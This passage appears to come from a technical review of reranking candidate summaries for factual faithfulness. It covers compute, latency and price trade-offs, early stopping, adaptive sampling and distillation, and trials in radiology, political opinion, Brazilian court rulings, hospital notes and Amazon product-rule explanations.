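Soetedjo and colleagues tested pools of 1 to 64 candidates from BART, PEGASUS and T5, choosing among them only by how well they agreed with each other. On CNN/DailyMail, the average of their factuality metrics generally improved as the pool grew. On XSum, it rose between 4 and 32 candidates and fell at 64. They suspect that heavily reworded summaries add noise to a large pool. However, these models are older, and the average includes the metric used to measure agreement. A scorer that compares summaries from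 a current model with the source could peak at a different pool size.

Wang and colleagues varied the pool from 4 to 8 and 12 summaries. For Llama-3.1-8B on Multi-News, AlignScore rose from 59.0 to 70.2 and then to 72.6. The scores for the pool of four are identical to those for ordinary summaries without any selection, so the first increase probably includes the whole effect of introducing the selector, and the smaller second increase may not mean that the gains are levelling off. Only the step from 8 to 12 shows what extra candidates add. It added 2.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 3.9 for PRIMERA.

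## What selection costs and what it saves

Reranking always takes more computation than showing the generator's first summary, because the system has to generate extra candidates and score all of them. It can save money or time only compared with other ways of improving faithfulness, such as having a large language model judge the candidates or revise the summary.

### Counting operations

A language model performs roughly two arithmetic operations, a multiplication and an addition, per parameter for each token it reads or writes. This estimate leaves out the comparisons between tokens in the attention heads, which add more work as texts get longer. If a model activates only some of its parameters for each token, only those parameters count.

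Suppose the generator has 70 billion parameters, the scorer has 0.4 billion, the source is 2,000 tokens long, and each summary is 150 tokens. The generator needs 140 billion operations per token, so reading the source takes 280 trillion operations and writing one summary takes 21 trillion, for a total of 301 trillion.

Generating eight summaries takes 280 + 8 × 21 = 448 trillion operations if the generator processes the source once and keeps the results in memory (caching). If it processes the source again for each summary, the total is 2,408 trillion.

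The scorer needs 0.8 billion operations per token. Processing the source and one candidate takes 1.7 trillion operations, and scoring all eight candidates takes 13.8 trillion, less than 5% of the operations needed to generate one summary. Almost all of the extra computation in reranking therefore comes from generating the candidates.

| Step | Tokens processed | Trillion operations | Relative to one summary |
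|---|---|---|---|
| One summary | 2,150 | 301 | 1 |
| Eight summaries, source read once | 3,200 | 448 | 1.5 |
| Eight summaries, separate runs | 17,200 | 2,408 | 8 |
| Scorer, one reading per candidate | 17,200 | 14 | 0.05 |
| Scorer, sentence by sentence | 102,000 | 82 | 0.27 |
| Pairwise scorer, 7 readings | 16,100 | 13 | 0.04 |
| Pairwise scorer, 14 readings | 32,200 | 26 | 0.09 |
| Pairwise scorer, 56 readings | 128,800 | 103 | 0.34 |
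| Large judge, source already cached | 1,200 | 168 | 0.6 |
| Large judge, source read once | 3,200 | 448 | 1.5 |
| Large judge, source reread each time | 17,200 | 2,408 | 8 |

The fifth row is closer to the way many small scorers work, including those in *MiniCheck*, which check one sentence at a time against chunks of the source. If the source has five chunks of 400 tokens and each summary has six sentences of 25 tokens, the scorer reads the whole source six times per candidate. That multiplies its work by six, but scoring all eight candidates still takes only about a quarter as much compute as generating one summary.

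A pairwise scorer reads the source and two candidates together, a total of 2,300 tokens per reading. The table covers a full comparison (56 readings) and a single pass with each pair read in both orders (14 readings) or in one order (7 readings). The 7-reading pass takes slightly less work than scoring the eight candidates separately. These figures assume that the scorer accepts 2,300 tokens at once, which many small encoders can't do.

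The last three rows are for a judge with 70 billion parameters that rates each candidate with a single token. If it processes the source again for each candidate, it does 175 times as much computation as the scorer, which is the ratio of their sizes. If the source is already in its cache, it does about 12 times as much. This is possible when the generator judges its own candidates and both prompts begin with the same text. A different model would have to process the source once, which raises the ratio to about 33.

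These ratios overstate what a developer saves, because the system has to write the eight candidates whichever model judges them. If the system reads the source once while writing, then writing and judging the candidates takes 462 trillion operations with the small scorer. With the large judge, it takes 616 trillion if the source is already cached, 896 trillion if the judge reads it once, and 2,856 trillion if the judge rereads it for each candidate. The small scorer therefore saves 25%, 48% or 84% of the total, respectively. The saving is much greater for pairwise judging without caching, since 56 readings by the large model would take as much computation as writing 60 summaries.

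Having the generator revise its first summary takes less compute than reranking eight candidates if the source is cached, but more if it isn't. The model reads the source and the summary and writes a new version, which takes 322 trillion operations, or 42 trillion with a cached source. Including the first summary, the total is 623 trillion, or 343 trillion with caching. But revision may achieve little without information about where the errors are, as in the trial on discharge instructions by Seethakantha and colleagues.

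### Delay

A method that uses fewer operations isn't always faster. A model can process all the tokens of a source in parallel, but it writes a summary one token at a time, and for each new token the GPU has to fetch the model's parameters from memory. A GPU generating a single summary spends much of its time waiting for those parameters, but if it generates eight at once, it can use each fetch for all eight.

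Sun, Haider and colleagues (2024) explain in *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection* that the number of candidates has little effect on the delay if the hardware can process them all in parallel. In their tests, a GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory could hold 120 responses at once from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The extra candidates still use capacity that a busy service could have given to other users, so they cost money even when they don't add to the delay.

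Reranking delays the first words of a summary. A chatbot can normally display a summary while writing it, but with reranking it can display nothing until the slowest candidate is finished and the scorer has run. Scoring eight candidates would add two seconds at the rate Faujdar and Kadvani measured on a laptop processor, which was four candidates a second.

In pairwise scoring, a single pass uses the least compute but may also be the slowest method, because each comparison has to wait for the winner of the previous one. Jiang and colleagues point out that the 56 readings in a full comparison are independent of one another, so enough hardware could run them all at once.

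Wan and colleagues measured how long their methods took per summary on XSum. The last column is the error rate on DAE, the metric that detects unsupported grammatical links.

| Method | Seconds per summary | DAE error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | 0.39 | 65.4% |
| Beam search, reranked | 0.77 | 56.3% |
| Beam search with lookahead | 3.00 | 52.5% |
| Greedy search after training on reranked summaries | 0.47 | 58.8% |
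| Greedy search after training on lookahead summaries | 0.49 | 58.0% |

Reranking took twice as long as greedy search, probably because it used beam search to keep ten candidates. Wan and colleagues report elsewhere that their greedy runs took about two hours and their beam-search runs about four, which would account for the whole difference. Scoring probably added little time, since the reranker in this test seems to have used only BS-Fact, which is quick to compute. The composite scorer that their human readers evaluated would take longer because it runs three more metrics.

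Lookahead took almost four times as long as reranking because it completes several possible summaries at every step and discards most of them. Human readers rated lookahead's summaries highest, so a developer who can accept a three-second wait might still prefer it.

Large models can also compare texts quickly if developers limit the models' input and output. Wu and colleagues cut the time for pairwise reranking of search results from 61.36 to 0.37 seconds per query, using four A100 GPUs.

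| Change | Seconds before | Seconds after |
|---|---|---|
| Model with 2.85 billion parameters instead of 20 billion | 61.36 | 22.50 |
| 5 documents instead of 25 | 22.50 | 3.27 |
| Less precise numbers for the model's weights | 3.27 | 2.23 |
| Each pair read in one order only | 2.23 | 1.11 |
| Answers limited to one token | 1.11 | 0.37 |

Only the cut to five documents reduced accuracy. On one of the two datasets, the share of queries with the correct document ranked first fell from 59% to 52%. The smaller model was slightly more accurate than the larger one. The study used search results, so it doesn't show that a model with 2.85 billion parameters can find subtle errors in summaries.

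### Prices in 2024 and 2026

The best-known cost comparison between small checkers and large models is from 2024. Checking about 13,000 test items cost $0.24 with the 770-million-parameter *MiniCheck* model, $107 with GPT-4 and $165 with Claude 3 Opus. *MiniCheck* was about 450 times cheaper than GPT-4 and nearly as accurate on that test.

The $107 for GPT-4 is what OpenAI charged for the calls, while the $0.24 for the small model is an estimate the researchers made by timing their own GPU and multiplying by a rental price of $0.80 an hour. That $0.24 covers 18 minutes of continuous work. A service that rented the same GPU all day to do those 13,000 checks would pay $19.20, and GPT-4 would cost less than six times as much. The small model is much cheaper only if the GPU is kept busy or the service already has spare capacity.

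Splitting each claim into separate facts doubled the cost of using GPT-4 to $212 but raised balanced accuracy by only 0.3 points. On summaries of interviews and council meetings, having GPT-4 judge all the sentences of a summary in one call instead of separately reduced the cost from $16.70 to $6.72, with almost no change in accuracy.

Large models have since become cheaper. The documents and claims in the test contain about 7.7 million words, or roughly 10 million tokens. In late 2026, Anthropic charges $2 per million tokens of uncached input to Claude Sonnet 5.5. The input for one pass through the test would therefore cost about $20, which is a fifth of what GPT-4 cost but still more than 80 times what the small model cost.

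Discounts for cached input matter more for reranking because the judge processes the same source repeatedly. A cached token costs 2.5% of the normal input price for Claude Fable 5.2, 5% for Opus 5.5 and 10% for most of Anthropic's older models. The first reading, which stores the source for five minutes, costs 1.25 times the normal price. If a judge processes a source eight times, the total is 1.4 to 2.0 times the normal price of one reading instead of 8 times, a saving of 76–82% on the source.

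The next table shows what the example with eight candidates costs at OpenAI's 2026 prices for its chat-latest model. The company charges $5 per million tokens for input, $0.50 for cached input and $30 for output. The table excludes any fee for storing the source.

| Step | Cost in cents |
|---|---|
| One summary | 1.45 |
| Eight summaries, source cached after the first | 5.3 |
| Judging eight, source not cached | 8.6 |
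| Judging eight, source already cached | 1.4 |
| Judging eight, source already cached, 500 tokens of reasoning each | 13.4 |

Eight summaries cost 3.7 times as much as one, although they take only 1.5 times as many operations. One reason is that an output token costs six times as much as an input token, but both count as the same number of operations. Another is that the customer pays a reduced price for each reading of the source from the cache, even though the model doesn't process it again.

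Having the judge write 500 tokens of reasoning per candidate adds 12 cents, compared with 1.4 cents for all the input. It also raises the judge's operation count from 12 to 53 times the scorer's, and it takes time because the judge generates the tokens one by one. But reasoning can make a judge more accurate, as it did for ChatGPT in Luo and colleagues' study, so leaving it out may lower the quality of the choice.

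At these prices, replacing a judge with a small scorer saves little if the judge uses a cached source and gives one-token answers. Writing the candidates costs 5.3 cents and judging them costs 1.4 cents, so even a free scorer would cut the total by only 21%. If the judge writes out its reasoning, a free scorer would cut the total by 72%.

### Stopping weak candidates early

The simplest way to reduce computation is to generate fewer tokens. Speculative rejection, a method from Sun and colleagues, does this by dropping weak candidates before they are finished. The generator starts more responses than the GPU has memory to complete. When the memory is nearly full, a reward model trained to rate general quality scores the unfinished responses. The system drops a fixed share, such as the lowest-scoring half, and continues with the rest. It repeats this each time the memory fills up, then returns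 the finished response with the highest score.

Stopping low-scoring responses early works because early scores partly predict final ones. In one example, the user asks how to steal money from a bank account. A response that begins with a refusal scores 2.92 partway through and 8.19 when complete, while one that begins to explain how hackers work scores −1.88 and then −0.50. For one set of 1,000 responses, Sun and colleagues calculated that applying an ideal score cutoff after 256 tokens would have avoided generating 85.5% of the tokens without losing the best response, although in practice the ideal cutoff isn't known in advance.

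With Llama-3-8B as the generator, speculative rejection on one GPU reached reward scores that ordinary selection needed 16 to 32 GPUs to reach. But ordinary selection chose from up to 3,840 responses in these tests. The savings were also smaller for a version of Llama that wrote shorter responses, because the memory filled less often.

A summarizer that writes eight candidates of 150 tokens gains much less from dropping candidates early. If it drops half of them after 50 tokens, it writes 800 tokens instead of 1,200, which saves 56 trillion operations. Scoring the unfinished summaries offsets some of this saving, so the total falls from 462 to 412 trillion operations, or 11%.

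Faithfulness is also harder to judge than general quality when a summary is only partly written. Wan and colleagues used lookahead to complete each summary before scoring it because current faithfulness metrics expect full summaries. An unfinished sentence may not contain a claim that a scorer can check, and a summary that starts out faithful may still introduce errors later.

Scoring only at the end of each sentence would avoid part of the problem. If a summary's score is that of its worst sentence, that score can only stay the same or fall as the summary grows. The system could then drop a candidate as soon as one of its sentences scores below the worst sentence of a finished summary, without losing the eventual winner. This wouldn't be safe if the score were an average over sentences, because later sentences can raise the average.

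### Sampling more only when needed

A system can also write one summary, score it, and write another only if the score is too low. The pass-or-fail scorer in the first section, which passes 78% of all candidates, shows how much this could save. With a limit of N candidates, the average number written is

(1 − 0.22ᴺ) / 0.78

With a limit of eight, the system writes 1.28 candidates on average. The first candidate to pass is as likely to be faithful as one drawn at random from all that pass, so the system shows a faithful summary 92.3% of the time, the same as if it had written all eight. With the source cached, the average work is 280 + 1.28 × (21 + 1.7) = 309 trillion operations, 3% more than for one unscored summary and a third less than for eight scored ones.

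For 22% of sources, the user waits for at least one extra summary. Sources that the generator always gets wrong use more attempts than the others. The scorer passes 30% of unfaithful summaries, so for these sources the system writes an average of 3.1 summaries before the scorer accepts one or the system reaches its limit.

Unlike ordinary reranking, the method also depends on the scorer's threshold. If the scorer rates every candidate too high, the method would accept the first one almost every time. With finely graded scores, stopping at the first acceptable summary also means missing any better one that might have come later. The calculation leaves out this loss because the scorer in the example gives only two ratings.

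### Training the generator on the reranker's choices

The last two rows of the table of timings show another way to save: distillation, which trains the generator to write summaries like the ones the reranker would choose. The system first reranks summaries of the training articles. Wan and colleagues then train a new BART model on two targets for each article, the human reference y and the reranker's choice y_gen, with the loss

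L = CE(y′, y) + λ × CE(y′, y_gen)

where y′ is the new model's output, CE is the ordinary cross-entropy loss, and λ is 1. Once trained, the model writes a single summary by greedy search, with no other candidates and no scorer.

The trained model cut the time per summary from 0.77 to 0.47 seconds and kept most of the benefit of reranking. Compared with greedy search, reranking lowered the DAE error rate by 9.0 points, and the trained model lowered it by 6.6. For lookahead, the trained model kept 7.3 points of the 12.9-point reduction and cut the time from 3.00 to 0.49 seconds.

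Wan and colleagues also repeated the process, using each new model as the generator for the next round of reranking. After two rounds, the model beat the original reranker, with a DAE error rate of 54.0%, and after five rounds the rate fell to 45.9%. But ROUGE-L also fell, from 36.6 after the first round to 33.6 after the fifth. The human evaluation didn't include any of these models, so only automatic metrics support the claim that they are more faithful.

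Distillation moves the extra computation from use to training. Generating the reranked summaries took three hours on eight GPUs, and training took another five, or 64 GPU-hours in total. The distilled system saves 0.30 seconds per summary, so it would have to write about 770,000 summaries to recover that time. For lookahead, training takes 120 GPU-hours but saves 2.51 seconds per summary, so about 170,000 summaries are enough. Both estimates assume that the time per summary was measured on the same kind of GPU used for training.

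### Labels, and a change of generator

Training a small scorer takes little computing. Jiang and colleagues trained PairRanker in two days on a single GPU, which would cost about $38 at the hourly price in *MiniCheck*. Labels can cost much more. Wan and colleagues paid crowd workers up to $0.25 per judgment and collected three judgments for each summary sentence. At the top rate, 1,000 labelled sentences cost $750 and 10,000 cost $7,500, before any platform fees.

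Labelling summaries with a large model is far cheaper than paying people to do it. At OpenAI's prices for chat-latest, labelling 1,000 summaries, the number Chuang and colleagues used, would cost about $17 if each source is 2,000 tokens long and each answer is 200. Having people check 70 of the labels, with three judgments each, would add about $53.

Synthetic data has its own drawbacks. GPT-4 wrote documents for *MiniCheck* that were meant to leave a claim unsupported, but 53% of them supported it anyway, and the researchers had to discard those. Three of the researchers labelled 80 of the remaining examples by hand, taking about 100 seconds for each, and found that about 20% of the automatic labels were wrong. At that speed, one person would need nearly 400 hours to label all 14,000 examples.

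Switching to a new generator can mean repeating some of this work, depending on the scorer's inputs. PairRanker needs only the text, so it could rank GPT-3's summaries without retraining. The attention-based detector from Chuang and colleagues loses accuracy when applied to another model. When they trained it on answers to questions and tested it on summaries by the 13-billion-parameter Llama, its area under the ROC curve was 0.84 if the training data came from the same model and 0.735 if they came from the 7-billion-parameter version.

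When a developer changes generators, even a scorer that reads only text needs to be tested again, because it may do little better than chance on the newer generator's summaries, as AlignScore did. The developer needs at least a new set of labelled candidates, including several for the same source, and has to retrain the scorer if it no longer picks the faithful ones. Distillation must be repeated in full for the new generator, and a company that uses a commercial model may have no way to train it at all.

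## Where such rescoring has been tried, proposed or put into products

Most trials so far have used news articles. Researchers have also reranked summaries of political commentary, chest X-ray reports and court rulings. Of these, only the political trial had people check whether the chosen summaries were more faithful. The radiology trial used automatic measures of medical content, and the legal trial used ROUGE. Researchers working on hospital notes and on Amazon's product listings have used similar scores for other purposes, such as finding sentences to rewrite or text for a person to check.

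### Radiology: predicting what the radiologist would write

A radiology report usually has a findings section, which describes what the image shows, and an impression, which gives the main conclusions. In the test reports from MIMIC-CXR, a large collection of chest X-ray reports, the findings average 71 words and the impressions 22. Xie, Zhou and colleagues (*FactReranker*, 2023) trained a BART model to write the impression from the findings, then built a reranker to choose among ten candidates. They cite an earlier study in which 30% of machine-written impressions contained factual errors.

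The reranker compares texts by their medical facts. A model trained on RadGraph, a set of annotated radiology reports, picks out the medical words in a text. It labels each one as a part of the body or as an observation that is present, uncertain or absent, and notes whether the word has a link to another. A fact is the combination of the word, its label and this note. If two texts contain the sets of facts A and B, their RadGraph score is

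2 × |A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

For example, if one text has three facts, the other has five, and they share two, the score is 4/8, or 50%. An effusion (a build-up of fluid) reported as present in one text doesn't match one reported as absent in the other.

BART's usual output scored 45.97 on average when compared with the radiologists' own impressions. An oracle that picked the best of ten beam-search candidates scored 64.35, but one that picked the best of ten random samples scored only 49.62.

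A reranker in use has no radiologist's impression to compare candidates with. Choosing the candidate that shared the most facts with the findings instead gave worse results than beam search alone. One report shows why, with findings that describe clear lungs, normal contours, no effusion, and an unchanged fracture of two surgical wires. The radiologist's impression was "No evidence of acute cardiopulmonary process." It would score zero against the findings because none of its three medical words appears in them. A candidate consisting only of "The lungs are clear" would share two facts with the findings and score about 21%, although it gives no overall conclusion.

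FactReranker therefore predicts the facts that the impression should contain. Xie and colleagues trained their BART model further to turn the list of facts in the findings into the list in the radiologist's impression. FactReranker then picks the candidate whose facts best match the predicted list. For the report about the wires, it predicted the three facts in the impression exactly.

The next table shows how well each method ranked the ten candidates. The reciprocal rank is 1 if the method ranks the best candidate first, 1/2 if second, and so on. A random order would average about 29%.

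| Method | Average reciprocal rank | RadGraph score |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 51.8% | 44.3 |
| Match with the findings | 44.0% | 38.2 |
| Match with the predicted facts | 72.6% | 53.2 |
| Oracle | 99.9% | 60.1 |

In the main comparison, FactReranker raised the RadGraph score from 45.10 to 53.17, which closes 42% of the gap to the oracle's 64.35. The share is 56% when calculated from the slightly different figures in the table, and Xie and colleagues do not explain the difference. A generator trained by reinforcement learning to raise its RadGraph score reached only 48.23. FactReranker also raised CheXbert F1, which compares texts on 14 medical conditions and had no role in the selection, from 71.0 to 76.4. Oddly, the oracle's choices scored only 74.6 on this measure. This is possible because the oracle maximizes only the RadGraph score, but it is another reason to treat the exact figures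 with caution.

Matching candidates to a predicted impression favours those that include what a radiologist would consider important. An entailment model doesn't do this, because it only checks whether the source supports the candidate. But if BART wrongly predicts that the impression will mention pneumonia, FactReranker will favour a candidate that mentions pneumonia, even if nothing in the findings supports it. The prediction and the candidates come from the same findings and the same base model, so they may well share errors.

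The score also depends on wording. In another example from the study, the radiologist again wrote "No evidence of acute cardiopulmonary process", and beam search ranked "Unremarkable chest radiographic examination" first. That candidate scored zero, although many readers would take it to mean much the same thing. Some of FactReranker's gain may therefore come from predicting radiologists' usual phrases. No radiologist rated the chosen impressions, so the study can't show how many real errors the reranker removed.

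FactReranker's scorer is also not small compared with its generator, since both are versions of the same BART model. But the scorer writes only one list of predicted facts per report. Scoring each candidate then requires only extracting its facts and making a simple set comparison with that list.

### Political opinion: more supported points, few errors removed

Ri and colleagues, whose definitions of coverage and faithfulness appear in the first section, used reranking to summarize one political side's view of a topic. Each source was a set of about five opinion pieces from either the left or the right. Llama-3.1-8B wrote nine summaries of each set, and they prompted a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, to rate the summaries for coverage and faithfulness. The system kept the highest-rated summary, so it used a large model as the reranker rather than a small classifier.

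Annotators then listed the key points in the sources and in the summaries. The table gives averages per summary. In "self-refine", Llama criticized and rewrote its own summary three times. In "debate", three copies of a model revised their answers after reading each other's.

| Method | Supported points | Unsupported points | Points left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| One summary | 1.338 | 0.765 | 3.059 |
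| Self-refine | 1.412 | 0.794 | 2.912 |
| Debate | 1.368 | 0.735 | 2.971 |
| Reranking | 1.544 | 0.735 | 2.882 |
| Training on the reranker's preferences | 1.721 | 0.618 | 2.500 |

Reranking raised the faithfulness score from 0.642 to 0.673 and coverage from 0.347 to 0.410. Very little of the gain in faithfulness came from removing errors, so reranking had almost no benefit for a user worried about false statements. All the averages fit whole-number totals for 68 summaries, which would mean that the ordinary summaries had 52 unsupported points and the reranked ones 50. Supported points rose from 91 to 105. Faithfulness here is the share of a summary's points that the source supports, so adding supported points raises it even when the number of errors stays the same.

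Even the rise in supported points is uncertain, at about 1.3 standard errors if the two sets of summaries are independent. The reranked summaries did not copy more, though, as the share of four-word sequences that were new rose slightly, from 93.0% to 94.9%.

The two methods based on rewriting did no better. Ri and colleagues let the model refine its own summary for up to 18 rounds, and automatic scores improved for coverage but not for faithfulness. Training Llama on pairs of higher- and lower-rated summaries worked best, with 42 unsupported points.

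A separate test suggests why a prompted judge might do little to remove errors. Reranking requires a scorer to give a higher score to the more faithful of two summaries of the same source. Ri and colleagues measured how often each scorer did this on their 370 constructed summaries.

| Scorer | Correlation with true faithfulness | More faithful summary scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted Mistral-7B | 0.706 | 53.7% |
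| AlignScore | 0.650 | 77.3% |
| UniEval | 0.629 | 76.8% |
| MiniCheck | 0.578 | 74.7% |
| Guessing | – | 50.0% |

The prompted model had the highest correlation but chose between summaries of the same source little better than chance. Ties may explain part of this. If a judge gives whole-number ratings from 1 to 5, two summaries of the same source will often get the same rating, and the test may count a tie as a failure. A classifier that outputs a probability rarely produces exact ties. The judge in this test was Mistral-7B. Qwen2.5-14B, which did the reranking, may judge better or worse. Still, three scorers far smaller than the prompted model ranked summaries of the same source much more accurately. Ri and colleagues used AlignScore to evaluate the finished summaries but not to choose them, so it is unknown whether choosing with it would have removed more errors.

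### Court rulings in Portuguese

LegalSumm, a Brazilian system for summarizing court rulings, uses an entailment model to choose among candidate summaries. Rulings are often too long for a summarizer to read in full, so LegalSumm creates several "views" of each ruling, and its summarization models write a candidate from each. An entailment module then judges how faithful the candidates are to the ruling. The chosen summaries had higher ROUGE scores, but this is only weak evidence of faithfulness.

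In the news trials, all the candidates came from the same text. Here they come from different views of the ruling, so one may draw on the judges' reasoning and another on the facts of the case. The scorer's choice can therefore also determine which part of the ruling the user learns about. A scorer that can read only part of the ruling would favour candidates drawn from that part.

Paula, Westhelle and colleagues, a team that includes one of LegalSumm's developers, later tested how reliable entailment models are in Portuguese. Their September 2025 paper, *How Faithful Are Your Summaries?*, introduced VeriSumm, the first large dataset for detecting unfaithful summaries in that language. Models without training on the task performed poorly to moderately, and fine-tuning improved them. But the team found that the models relied heavily on word overlap, the same shortcut that had caused errors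 in the English models in 2019.

This shortcut is especially risky in law because legal summaries reuse fixed phrases from the ruling, so even a badly wrong candidate may overlap heavily with it.

### Hospital notes: rewriting flagged sentences

When every candidate contains an error, rewriting the wrong sentences might still help. *AgenticSum* (Piya and Beheshti, 2026) describes a system that writes and repairs a single summary of a clinical note in several steps. The system first drops the sentences of the note that seem least important, based on a language model's attention weights. A language model then drafts a summary from the rest, and a detector checks each sentence of the draft in two ways.

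In one check, a language model is prompted to judge whether the full note explicitly supports the sentence, without using medical knowledge or accepting plausible inferences. The other check, AURA, measures the share of the generator's attention that goes to the source as it writes the sentence. AURA resembles the lookback ratio but uses total attention instead of averages per token. In the earlier example with a lookback ratio of 0.17, AURA would be 0.8.

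The system flags a sentence if the language model labels it unsupported or if its AURA score is below a threshold. The system then uses another prompt to rewrite the flagged sentences and runs the detector on the new version. It stops when the average AURA score barely changes between rounds, when a round flags nothing that the previous round didn't, or after a fixed number of rounds.

Under these rules, if the same sentence fails twice and nothing new fails, the process can end with that sentence still in the summary. Errors can also remain because the rewriting step uses the shortened note, while the detector's language model uses the full one. If the first step dropped the sentence with the correct dose of a drug, the detector may flag the wrong dose in the summary, but the rewriting step cannot find the right one.

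Twenty-three people compared drafts with repaired summaries in three cases and rated how severe the unsupported content was, from 1 (none) to 5.

| Case | Draft | Repaired | Raters who found more unsupported content in the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychiatric | 3.74 | 1.91 | 21 of 23 |
| Cardiopulmonary | 3.91 | 2.09 | 18 of 23 |
| Oncology | 4.13 | 1.96 | 20 of 23 |

The raters clearly preferred the repaired versions, but three cases are weak evidence about clinical notes in general. Piya and Beheshti used only drafts that contained errors, so the test can't measure how often the system damages a sound draft. Only four of the raters listed a basic medical degree, and another four had doctorates, some of which may have been medical.

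A wider test used Llama-3-8B as the judge on the same five-point scale. AgenticSum's summaries of hospital notes averaged 1.88 for unsupported content, compared with 2.11 for Llama-3.2-3B without the extra steps. On summaries of conversations between doctors and patients, the scores were 2.08 and 2.20. These gains are much smaller than those in the three cases. Another system, ConTextual, scored higher than AgenticSum for factual consistency on the hospital notes, at 4.55 compared with 4.01.

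Piya and Beheshti did not compare repair with choosing among several drafts, so it is still unclear which method removes more errors for the same amount of computation. A system could also rerank the drafts first and repair only the top-ranked one. It would then have to score the repaired draft again, since a rewritten sentence can contain a new error.

### Amazon: finding explanations that need a human check

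*ReScorer* (2024), by Mohta, de Silva and colleagues at Amazon, comes closest to commercial use. Amazon needs to know which products fall under a given rule, such as a ban on selling sky lanterns in dry regions. A language model takes the rule and a product listing and outputs whether the rule applies, with a reason. The team proposed scoring the reason and sending products with low scores to a human auditor. They tested the scorer on tasks from several Amazon programs but did not report results from a live service.

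ReScorer starts from 14 existing metrics, known together as ROSCOE. Some measure how similar the reason is to the rule and the listing, one uses an entailment model to detect contradictions between the reason and either of them, and others measure repetition and grammar. A logistic regression, which Lookback Lens also uses, then combines the metrics into one score between 0 and 1.

Human judgments determine the weights, as in the composite scorer that Wan and colleagues used for news. Mohta and colleagues found that fixed weights would not suit this task, because a good reason often repeats words, for example when explaining that a product is glue bars and not a glue gun, and the repetition metrics penalize this.

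The main difficulty was a lack of bad examples, as only 52 of the 2,962 reasons people had rated were low quality. The researchers added artificial ones by attaching real reasons to the wrong products. These reasons usually came from a different task in the easy version, and from the same task but another product in the hard version. The next table uses Somers' D, which is 1 when a scorer ranks all good reasons above all bad ones, 0 when its scores have no relation to quality, and −1 when the order is reversed.

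| Scorer | Human-rated reasons only | With easy mismatches | With hard mismatches | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.31 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Plain average of the 14 metrics | 0.21 | −0.02 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Claude 2, prompted several times | 0.23 | 0.85 | 0.26 | 0.55 |
| ReScorer | −0.11 | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.62 |
| ReScorer, trained on human ratings only | 0.22 | 0.49 | −0.09 | 0.19 |

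ReScorer beat Claude overall and cost $225 per million reasons instead of $2,000. But its lead comes from the artificial mismatches, especially the easy ones. On the reasons that people had rated, it did worse than Claude and slightly worse than having no scorer. This part of the test is very noisy, because a fifth of the data contains only about ten low-quality reasons. Even random scores got −0.31 on it, although their true value is zero. The result gives no evidence that ReScorer works on real errors, though it doesn't prove that it fails on them.

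Some of ReScorer's successes look promising. For example, it gave a low score to a language model's reason that claimed a card reader's listing mentioned "64gb" and a Samsung tablet. Metrics of this kind cannot handle other cases, such as reasons about whether a vegetable oil is for cooking or for the skin. Listings for both kinds use words such as "organic" and "cold-pressed", so a scorer needs the right answer to judge the reason.

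The same score could rerank several reasons for one product, but this would be risky. The most convincing reason might support the wrong decision, and the auditor would then never see the weaker ones that might have raised doubts.

### When every candidate scores badly

Reranking always selects a candidate, even when none is good enough to show. Google's chatbot LaMDA and DeepMind's question-answering system GopherCite, both from 2022, used learned scorers to choose which of several replies to show. GopherCite could also withhold an answer when confidence was low. A summarizer can do the same with a rule for when to withhold a summary.

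The simplest rule is to warn the user if all the candidates fail. It gets weaker as the number of candidates grows, because each one gives the scorer another chance to pass an unfaithful summary. In the middle case from the first section, every candidate is unfaithful for 10% of sources and the scorer wrongly passes 30% of unfaithful candidates. If its mistakes are independent, all N candidates for such a source fail with probability 0.7ᴺ, so the rule catches 70% of these sources with one candidate, 24% with four and 6% with eight.

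Counting the candidates that pass works better. For the other 90% of sources, a candidate passes with probability 8/9 × 0.9 + 1/9 × 0.3, or 83%. If the system writes eight candidates and warns the user when three or fewer pass, it catches 81% of the sources with no faithful candidate and warns for only about 0.5% of the others. The advantage disappears if all eight candidates contain the same error and the scorer treats them alike, because then all of them pass or none do, and either rule would catch 70%.

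A low score can also mean that the scorer has failed. When Xie and colleagues skipped the extra training for FactReranker's prediction step, the model produced broken lists of facts. Every candidate then got the same score, and the system fell back on the one that beam search had ranked first. A user would have seen a normal-looking summary, with no sign that the check had failed. A system should treat an empty prediction or a source too long for the scorer as "not checked" and tell the user.

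The warning "This summary could not be confirmed against the document" is more accurate than "This summary is wrong", because many rejected summaries are faithful (8 of every 22 in the first section's original example).

What else the system should show depends on the reader. Piya and Beheshti note that in hospitals a responsible practitioner normally reviews, corrects and approves a draft before its release. The practitioner could use a doubtful summary if the system marked the unsupported sentences and placed the closest passages of the record beside them. A reader without the time or training to check the record is better served by a link to the document and no summary. Sentences copied from the document could replace the summary if the system includes enough context to show whom they are about.
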